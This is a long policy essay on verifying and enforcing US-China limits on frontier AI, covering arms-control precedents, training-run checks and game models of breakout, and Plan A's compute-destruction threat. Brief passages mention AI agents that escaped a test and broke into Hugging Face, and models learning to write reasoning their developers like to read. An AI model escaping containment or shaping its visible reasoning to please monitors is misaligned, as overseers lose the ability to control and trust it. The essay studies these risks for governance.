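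If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, this upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always be possible, even if cheating could quickly produce a decisive weapon. Perfect monitoring would detect the cheating at once, and the rival would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

This result applies only partly to AI. In the model, weapons are purely an expense, which both countries would like to avoid. Training better AI also produces things people buy, so a limit has a cost the model leaves out.

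Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three very different cases, one of which is Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him personally. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with coup plotters. But American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

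Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could easily see it. They could not agree to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain's First Lord of the Admiralty feared that visitors would discover the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far British stocks of war material had fallen.

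In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. It later asked for access to just one production plant, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type but did not reveal the design of permitted missiles. The two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on that basis.

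Cabinet papers, memoirs and captured Iraqi tapes support the claim that leaders worried about exposure. They are weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because anyone who dislikes a deal for other reasons can still object to the spying. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of what American AI companies consider vital secrets may be equally harmless to reveal.

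### Where AI data centres fit

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI a framework by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who describe technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If it is high, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

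Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. The table gives examples of what they found.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyberweapons and modern satellites: no agreements |

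The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons show how both problems together can ruin a negotiation. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, so Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have resolved the dispute, but by the 1980s both sides' armed forces relied so heavily on satellites that the United States considered the exposure too dangerous. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or ships.

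Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the same group as drones and cyberweapons, because the difference between military and civilian AI is hidden in software and both kinds will spread everywhere. Their argument is weaker against a limit on large training runs, which applies whatever the AI is for. An inspector then only has to tell a large run from a small one, and training from serving customers. A frontier data centre is also a huge building that uses a lot of power and cooling. Daley places it between a missile silo, which satellites can see, and a fermenter, which might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

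High integration is harder to deal with, because one data centre may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. But governments can separate a technology's uses. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the same Soviet rockets and launch sites served both the space programme and the military. Once the missiles were in silos, they were easy to tell apart from space rockets. The United States and China could similarly keep AI research in separate data centres from everything else. They would have less flexibility in how they used their chips, but inspectors would see much less that was unrelated to the inspection.

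How much monitoring rivals choose may also depend on their history. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can open the way to arms control. When it does, rivals that had informal understandings prefer light monitoring, while those that expected deception accept intensive checks. The United States and China look more like the second kind, so an agreement between them would probably require a lot of disclosure.

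### Warnings, declared sites and training records

A promise to warn each other about serious AI accidents would give away the least and would hardly change the American lead. After the Hugging Face break-in, the United States could have told Beijing that a group of agents had escaped from a test and which software flaws they had used. Such a warning would not prove compliance, because the sender decides what to report. China would learn that an unreleased American system could carry out such an attack, and Chinese hackers could use the flaws until someone fixed them.

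If a country declares its chips and data centres, inspectors can check the declaration. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes visits modelled on the START nuclear treaty, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and audit security. Chips are a good place to start because frontier AI depends on them, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that governments can control where the hardware goes or change its design. Plan A would use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

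China would learn from a declaration how much compute the United States has and how quickly it could put that compute to military use. It could also use the list of data centres to choose targets. But American companies already announce many of their sites, and satellites can see the buildings, so the United States would reveal less new information than China would. Coe and Vaynman found a similar difference in the Cold War, when Washington favoured inspections partly because the Soviet Union already knew so much about the more open United States. A declaration would not require either country to give up chips, so the United States would keep its compute advantage until a further agreement capped it.

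*Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors treat each secret government cluster differently, depending on how important it is to national security and how likely it is to run AI. This would protect military secrets, but a country could more easily hide a forbidden training run in a lightly inspected cluster.

Records of large training runs reveal more. Daley considers an agreement under which each country declares in advance any run above a set number of operations. Companies keep records that they cannot secretly alter, and a joint office checks them against the chip inventory and asks for a visit if the two don't match. Each side is warned when the other is about to train something powerful, and two rivals might accept this even if neither would accept a cap. Daley adds that a leading country that expected its advantage to become permanent would have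 no reason to join, since warning its rival would weaken that advantage.

China could learn from the records how often American laboratories train large models, how reliable their chips are and where the laboratories face shortages. It could guess when to expect the next model and prepare to copy it. China could use all this to plan, but it would not learn how to train a better model, so the United States would keep most of its advantage in methods.

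Better algorithms would gradually make any such threshold too high, and some models gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without new training. A monitor would then have to see the methods to judge how dangerous a run is, and these records omit them.

### Better analysis helps spies too

AI could reveal sensitive information from even routine records. Daley points out that software that can detect a forbidden training run could also combine permitted data with electricity use, satellite images, hiring and research papers to work out what a laboratory is planning. The records would stay valuable for years, so a country that handed them over in 2027 would have to consider what AI systems might find in them in 2035.

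Daley expects the fear of spying to reinforce itself. A country that fears spying shares less information, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

He does not measure how much such records would reveal. The missile talks of the 1980s show that the process can stop. The United States dealt with the fear of spying by asking for less access and using a better sensor, and it accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. How much doubt to accept is a political decision, as it was in 1963, when the superpowers argued over the number of inspections for a nuclear test ban.

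Daley's remedy is "filterability". Equipment and rules should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. If this worked, it would raise the limit on how open a country can safely be in Coe and Vaynman's model. Daley admits that nobody yet knows whether it can work against a hostile state.

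### Checks that reveal only the answer

An inspector can confirm a fact about a training run without seeing the run itself. One method is recomputation, which means repeating small parts of the work. It could go as follows:

1. Before training starts, the developer gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of its code and data. This is a short string of characters calculated from the files. Any change to the files changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the files from it.
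2. During training, devices attached to the network cables record fingerprints of the data that passes between the chips.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors pick some parts of the run at random. The developer loads the original data for those parts into a sealed computer that both sides have examined, and the fingerprints confirm that it has changed nothing.
4. The sealed computer repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.
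5. It erases its memory, and both sides confirm this before anyone removes it.

The inspectors never see the code, the data or the weights. If the developer had falsified 1% of the run and the inspectors picked 300 parts at random, they would have a 95% chance of including at least one false part. Chips do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so the comparison has to tolerate small differences, and a clever developer might hide cheating within them. The method also works only on chips that the inspectors know about.

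Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics instead of a sealed computer to let a developer prove that a statement about its computation is true while revealing nothing else about it. Daley notes that this guarantee depends on stated assumptions and covers only the messages in the proof. A spy could still learn something from when the proofs arrive.

A cruder approach is to limit the chips. The draft treaty article would allow restrictions on how fast chips calculate or move data, so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors would need to see only the hardware, so training methods would stay secret. However, the United States would lose part of its compute advantage because it could no longer train models on the restricted chips.

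Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (August 2026) describes two verification projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system for a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. The paper includes no results from either project. It reports that in July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support such tools.

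Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that suitable monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. That estimate may be optimistic, because it comes from Plan A's supporting material and Alexander has recommended grants to groups building the technology. The best results Daley mentions come from research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. A rack or a narrow task is far simpler than a frontier training run on thousands of chips with a foreign intelligence service trying to interfere.

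*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI would be no harder than the problems that nuclear treaties have managed. The preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware, and building a partial monitoring system that governments could complete quickly once they had the political will. Without this work, a government that suddenly wanted an agreement would have to choose between trusting its rival and opening its laboratories.

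### Inspectors and embedded assessors

Inspectors can ask why a company changed a training run or notice something nobody thought to measure. They can also limit what they look at. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections of military systems that examine only selected parts, such as those that control the use of force, and confirm that AI cannot operate them. The rest of the weapon stays secret. This works for checking a narrow rule, but inspectors need to see much more to judge whether a new model is dangerous.

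AI companies withhold information even from assessors they have agreed to work with. METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to loss of control. METR could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not, but it could not ask the companies to describe their training in detail.

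Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the information. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. In another exercise, a single METR employee tested one company's defences from the inside for three weeks and had to keep his findings from his manager.

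Chinese inspectors would surely meet more resistance than METR, which does not compete with these companies. They could learn a great deal about compliance, but they would also remember any training methods they saw. Good methods are often simple enough to memorise, so searching inspectors at the door would not keep the methods secret. The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with two arrangements meant to keep methods from leaking.

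| Arrangement | How it works | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic security** | Researchers and auditors live on site and cannot leave or send information out | About 14% |
| **Filtered transparency** | Researchers and auditors come and go; both governments approve the reports that leave the site | About 47% |
| **Total research transparency** | The public can see nearly all research | About 67% |

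If these guesses are roughly right, the United States would lose more by letting researchers and auditors go home, which adds 33 percentage points to the leak, than by then publishing their work, which adds another 20. But the project's members say they are not security experts, and they do not estimate how long the leaks would take. A method that China learned from an inspector a year after its discovery would be worth much less to it than one it could read about immediately.

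### What total research transparency would publish

Plan A would separate two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would run finished models for customers and let out only the models' answers. Research centres, where companies train new models and run experiments, would be open to view. American and Chinese monitors there would make sure every company's machines kept full logs.

The logs would go into two stores. One would be sealed to everyone, including the company's own researchers, and would hold the model weights, the models' internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. The other would hold everything else, including the code and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone in the world could request material from it, and a public database would keep a copy of whatever left the site.

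A limit on outgoing data helps protect the weights. A research centre could cap its total outgoing traffic at about one megabyte a second and have users bid for a share. A training method that fits into a few megabytes of text would still get out in seconds. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a million megabytes at one byte per weight, so copying it would take almost 12 days even if a thief used the whole connection, and more than three years if the copy were hidden in 1% of the traffic. A model a tenth of that size would take about four months at the same 1% rate, so the limit protects large models much better than small ones.

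Outsiders could also buy computing time in the research centres and run the same experiments as company staff, for example on half-trained models. The plan would allow "anyone" to do this, which would include Chinese laboratories. They could then use American research chips as well as American methods, so some of the compute advantage would move to China even though the chips stayed in the United States.

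Ordinary use of AI would remain more private. Companies could run most tasks on somewhat older models without storing records. Inference centres would log risky work, such as robot design or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry those records to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

### How openness would help safety and enforcement

With this much access, METR would not have to guess which facts would matter. Its staff could read how a company trained a model, follow up on anything odd and discuss it with outside experts from the first day. Cotra thinks this would greatly speed up agreement on which practices are dangerous. She has direct experience of working with less access, though the plan would also make METR's work easier.

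Enforcement would become simpler too. Several companies say they want to avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because a model might learn to write what its developers like to read. "Too much" is hard to define in a law, but if everyone could see the training, researchers at competing companies could object as soon as someone went too far. Cheaters would also find it harder to evade thousands of strangers than a small team of auditors, because they could not predict what the strangers would look for.

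Publishing research might remove some of the reasons to take risks. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable words, but each company has a reason to explore designs that abandon this, in case a competitor does so first. If rivals could see every result immediately, such research would give a company little advantage. One critic thinks the AI Futures Project overstates this effect, because being first can be an advantage even when others follow quickly.

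Openness could also discourage some safety research. A company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if the whole world would see an embarrassing result. The AI Futures Project accepts that this "safety theater" is a drawback of openness, and that confidential auditing would cause less of it.

Without a procedure for settling disputes, transparency might let both governments see a dangerous project months before they could agree to stop it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards models that keep learning on the job, and companies and non-profits around the world soon notice. The discovery could be worth a fortune, but safety tests examine a model before its release, and a model that kept learning could change afterwards. A critic complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling a dispute over such a project.

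### What publication would do to company property and stolen secrets

Cotra expects that a government would have to force AI companies to give up their exclusive methods. Investors would then have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors could use at once. Plan A counts this as a benefit because it aims to slow progress in algorithms. But a country trying to stay ahead would lose part of its current advantage and some of the incentive to build a new one.

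How much the United States would lose through publication depends on how well it keeps secrets now. If Chinese spies are as deep inside American companies as Kokotajlo assumes, publication would give Beijing much that it already has or would soon get, and countries with weaker spies would gain more than China. If American secrets are safer than he thinks, the United States would lose more, and the faster diffusion would also help China catch up sooner.

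Stolen methods would lose their value once everyone could read them. Spies would probably turn to what remained secret, especially the weights. The companies could spend less on guarding their methods and more on guarding their weights. But a successful theft of the weights would be more dangerous, because the thief would already know how to improve the model.

### Methods that regulators could not control

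Plan A regulates large data centres but lets ideas circulate freely. One critic objects that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Inspectors could not then find every computer that could run it. The critic quotes Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects that after such a discovery tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Another critic worries that people could apply published techniques to open-weight models they have already downloaded. Protecting new weights would not prevent this.

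Scher and colleagues would ban the dangerous research for this reason. The AI Futures Project thinks algorithms are extremely difficult to keep secret and would rather have fewer new ones. Under Plan A, regulators steer companies towards improving their models with more compute, and publication makes it less profitable to look for better algorithms. The project also argues that some kinds of progress, such as huge collections of training exercises or software designed for particular chips, spread slowly even without secrecy.

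A participant in the discussion of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, the danger grows much more slowly than the usual figures suggest. At the usual threefold improvement a year, the compute needed for a given model falls a hundredfold in about four years. If only a tenth of that progress, measured in doublings, worked on small machines, the same fall would take about 42 years. But this calculation assumes steady improvement, and the critics fear a single discovery that changes how people build AI, the timing of which is hard to predict from past trends.

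The AI Futures Project recommends publication even though it knows this would help secret projects, because it considers bad regulation the greater danger. Someone who worries more about a hidden Chinese project, or about a breakthrough that needs few chips, has good reason to prefer filtered transparency or a ban on the research.

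## What stops a rival from cheating

Monitoring a rival protects a country only if the country can act on what it finds. The most dangerous violation is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, meant to win before the other side can respond.

### The response window

If one country begins a breakout, the other has to notice signs of it through inspections, records or intelligence, then decide whether they point to a serious violation or to something harmless, such as a faulty report. If its officials think the violation is serious, they act, perhaps by restarting their own research. The response window is the time they have before it is too late to respond. American officials separated the same tasks in 1989, when they considered how to verify the START nuclear treaty. They would have to collect information, judge how much a violation mattered, and have countermeasures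 ready in time.

Gan measures the response window by how long the follower needs to catch up. In the example with a six-month lead, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of a joint pause catches up after 12 months. If the leader takes D months to detect this and ℓ months to restart its own programme, it keeps some of its lead as long as D + ℓ is less than 12. Even with excellent monitoring, the leader loses its lead if officials take a year to agree on what the monitoring found.

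### The agreement game

Gan uses a game to work out when two governments would sign such an agreement and keep it. Each country's payoff depends on what both do:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

These values come from invented inputs. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries split control equally unless one breaks out unanswered. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 90% of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. An unanswered breakout is worth 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2.

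Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. An agreement changes the game as follows:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a breakout if one were under way.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
4. Each country then pauses or secretly advances.
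5. If monitors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country can restart, which leaves both with the race payoff of 1.0. If they find nothing in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

The threat to restart is believable because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6.

For a window of w months, the chance that monitors find nothing is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

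The cost of monitoring drops out because each country has already paid it. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, that is about 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Both countries will accept monitoring only if the agreement leaves them at least as well off as a race would. With monitoring at level m, the agreement gives each country 2.5 − 27m, while a race gives each 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, this maximum is above the minimum needed to deter cheating, so a deal is possible. Both countries prefer the minimum, which lowers each one's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64.

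At this level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It is a bad bet only because the cheater loses 1.5 if discovered and gains just 0.7 if it succeeds. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. To lower that to 10%, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. A government that does not trust its rival's leaders to weigh the odds this carefully would need much better monitoring than the game requires to be safe.

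Even a workable agreement can fail. If each country expects the other to race, racing is still the better choice for both.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's example, both countries keep installing chips during the pause and their compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more compute to cheat with. This shortens the response window even though the capability gap stays the same.

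| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Neither country will accept a monitoring level above 0.0556, so the shortest workable window is 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The actual window becomes shorter than that at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but the burden on each country would outweigh its gains from cooperating. If the leader needed a month to restart, the date would move to month 14.8, or to month 10.9 if it needed two.

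A rule that once gave enough warning can therefore stop doing so. If inspectors take ten months to detect a breakout, the leader has two months to spare at the start of the pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months, so the same inspectors would be too late.

An agreement could last longer if it also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by 32%. The same cut would lower the game's 10% risk to 6.8% and raise the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

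Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The agreement does not fail then, because only about four months of Gan's 36-month pause would remain, and the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could draw level. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

The window would not shrink if compute did not grow. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. A freeze that also stopped countries from installing new chips would therefore be easier to police over many years than a pause that let them keep adding chips.

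The dates depend on invented payoffs, and they change greatly when Gan replaces the game's risks with those from the full simulation. In the simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable at once, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately. A country that greatly fears AI has a reason to sign, but the same fear makes its threat to restart less convincing.

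### Adding the cost of exposure

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. The calculation below, which is not in Gan's paper, also includes the harm from exposing weaknesses and secrets to a rival, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

Suppose each country loses a fixed amount, k, by joining, whether or not anyone cheats. Since it cannot recover the loss by cheating, the least monitoring that deters does not change. But joining is now worthwhile only if 2.5 − k − 27m ≥ 1.0, so the most that both will pay for falls to

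m = (1.5 − k)/27.

At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring reduces each country's gain from cooperation by 0.86. No deal is possible if the loss k is more than about 0.64, or 43% of the gain before monitoring is subtracted. A smaller loss allows a deal but shortens it. The end dates in the table are estimates interpolated between Gan's published catch-up times.

| Loss from exposure (k) | Shortest workable window (months) | Cooperation ends |
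|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | Month 19 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | About month 15 |
| 0.4 | 9.4 | About month 9 |
| 0.6 | 11.5 | About month 2 |
| More than 0.64 | More than 12 | Never begins |

If the two countries lose different amounts, the limit depends on the one that loses more. If the leader has valuable methods to protect, a deal may be possible only with checks that reveal nothing except whether a rival is complying. Cheaper monitoring would also help: at half the cost, the agreement could start with a k of up to about 1.07.

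Total research transparency would raise k for the country with the better methods and speed up diffusion. If it doubled the rate of diffusion, cutting catch-up time to about 8 months, the largest loss compatible with a deal would fall from 0.64 to about 0.2. To compensate, transparency would have to make monitoring much cheaper or faster, which its supporters expect it to do.

### Policing a rival with as much compute

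The leader's compute advantage also helps it enforce the agreement. A follower with more compute relies less on diffusion, so it slows down less as it approaches a paused leader. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how much research the follower can do. The compute shares in the table use the model's square-root rule.

| Follower's research capacity, as a share of the leader's compute | Response window at the start (months) | Cooperation ends |
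|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (main example) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| About 7% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| About 18% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never begins |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never begins |

With equal compute, the window is 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring the follower therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

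IFP estimates that American laboratories have sixteen times China's compute, which would put China close to the 7% row. The main example may therefore already overstate how long an agreement with China could last.

If a leader trades away its compute advantage, the concession might persuade the rival to sign, but it would make the agreement harder to police and leave the leader less protected if deterrence failed. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader can do far more research, so it still reaches the end of the race first, even if it waits the full 36 months. To make its cheating decisive, the follower would have to use its temporary lead before the leader finishes.

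The problem is worse if the two countries also have equally capable AI, as Plan A intends. Any secret advance then immediately puts the cheater ahead, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not enough to win. Using Gan's numbers, no agreement is possible if six months of full-speed progress would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

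Being far ahead can also weaken an agreement. In Gan's model, if the leader would win 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, and cooperation ends at month 2.9. The model does not include how compute affects these shares, so it cannot identify the best size for a lead. It suggests that a leader should wait to give up chips until monitoring is cheap and it can respond quickly.

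### Plan A's control of chips

Plan A is meant to slow a secret breakout by controlling the chips it would need. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in the two countries or in places where one of them has great influence. Manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that the chips went to approved data centres.

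Each government would also move existing chips into data centres that the other could audit. Investigators might find only 98.5% of the chips, so Plan A assumes that a rival has hidden the rest and is using them to develop the most dangerous military AI it can. Plan A calculates that this hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

As a rough check using Gan's formulas, suppose a hidden project has 1.5% of the leader's initial compute, uses all of it for research and never adds any. It would take about 15 years to make the progress that the leader could make in 18 months at full speed. That is consistent with "more than a decade", but it leaves out any help from published research, which would be plentiful under Plan A. The estimate also depends on the search. If the searchers missed 6% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the project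 would need only about half as long.

The approved data centres are therefore a greater weakness in Plan A's enforcement than small secret projects, at least in the plan's first years, because a government that broke the agreement openly could try to use all of its chips at once.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's answer to that danger is mutually assured compute destruction, which Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. If one country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres, and it would expect the other to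 do the same in return.

Under Plan A, the two countries would deliberately make sabotage easy and agree in advance on what would justify it. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The plan needs such a drastic threat because it lets compute grow. It holds back software from about 2030, but total compute increases about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks, which is about 25 times faster. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day. The 2040 figure is a very long extrapolation, since nobody knows how research would proceed with 10,000 times as much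 compute. But even the 2033 figure would leave only days to respond, compared with months in Gan's example.

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to buildings made of dry tinder in a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. Banned methods add to the danger because they too would be public, so a country that broke the agreement could apply all of them at once.

Countries might therefore have to detect cheating within days and destroy the cheater's data centres just as quickly. Given more time, the cheater could send troops to defend the data centres, or save its best model and methods before the centres were destroyed. Forethought suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within China's reach but not America's, so the United States would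 have to trust China to destroy them.

Forethought worries most that the wronged country would not carry out its threat. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking could also protect a country that cheats. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres in response, China would lose its own. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy. China's president would have to accept an enormous and certain loss within days, to prevent a disaster that some of his advisers might doubt was coming.

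Mutual destruction of compute would also leave China further behind the United States. In the plan's scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that the other cannot destroy, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If the two countries destroyed the rest of each other's compute, China would fall from about half of America's compute to a tenth. This should reassure an American government that fears China would start the destruction, but it makes China's threat to punish American cheating less credible.

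As a threat, destruction has one advantage over the restart in Gan's game. A government that greatly fears AI might not want to rejoin a race but might be willing to destroy the machines that make the race possible. For a government that fears a rival's dominance more than AI itself, restarting would be the more believable threat. Plan A therefore depends on both countries staying very worried about AI through several changes of leadership.

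Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. The agreement, which is meant to keep people in control of AI, would also depend on AI systems that control weapons.

A simpler remedy is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. There would be far less compute to misuse if the deal collapsed, and the response window would shrink more slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. However, new software could leak to hidden projects, and some of it might produce models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A, but it makes a strong argument for keeping the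 choice open.

### Disputes and false alarms

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as cheating. In Plan A's story, they clash in 2031 over models that keep learning on the job. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and yell at each other over the phone until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that a deal needs rules for settling such disputes. Agreements normally limit countries' use of force to settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Without such rules, two governments that could each cripple the other's economy would have few options between arguing and mutual destruction. The critic also doubts that they could agree on a procedure. If only the United States and China voted, nobody could break a tie, and neither would want to give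 other countries the deciding vote.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. The author added that transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. This reasonably defends the plan as a goal, but it does not address the critic's main point, that governments would hesitate to sign something so incomplete.

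The critic also argues that AI lacks a clear warning signal. Radar can show both nuclear powers that missiles are in the air, and each knows the other can see them. But evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably come from experts who disagreed with one another. A government might then hesitate when the danger was real, or use ambiguous evidence to justify an attack it wanted to make for other reasons.

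Unequal dependence on compute could give one country a reason to destroy data centres even if nobody had cheated. If the American economy relied on AI chips more than the Chinese economy did, China might gain by destroying both countries' data centres. American officials could foresee this and refuse to sign the agreement. Chinese officials might fear that an unstable American president would start the destruction on a whim.

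The critic and Forethought disagree about whether destruction would help China. China would lose ground in compute, but it might suffer less economic damage. Beijing's priority would depend on whether it expected another AI race to follow.

The "continue" messages might ease some of these problems. A country could withhold them from part of its rival's chips for a few days while inspectors investigated, and then resume them. A mistake would be expensive but reversible, so a government could act on weaker evidence than it would need to bomb a data centre. This would work only if the government could stop the chips before a breakout succeeded.

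### How a country could leave

A country that can leave an agreement openly has less reason to break it in secret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) covers how an agreement that caps training compute should end or loosen. Finke assumes that neither side can switch off the other's chips, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Earlier treaties give little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and lapses. These agreements mainly set rules for a country that wants to leave early.

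Each way of ending an AI agreement has a weakness:

- An agreement with no planned end could continue after AI had become safe, and governments would be reluctant to give up so much freedom.
- A fixed end date is easy to check, but AI developers could spend the last months preparing to race.
- A council of experts could decide when AI was safe enough, but governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most.
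- A right to withdraw protects each country's freedom, but others may dispute how a country uses it. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Finke recommends keeping the limits in place for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for relaxing them. The cap would rise in steps as countries met those conditions. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, such as a non-member acquiring enough chips to rival the members.

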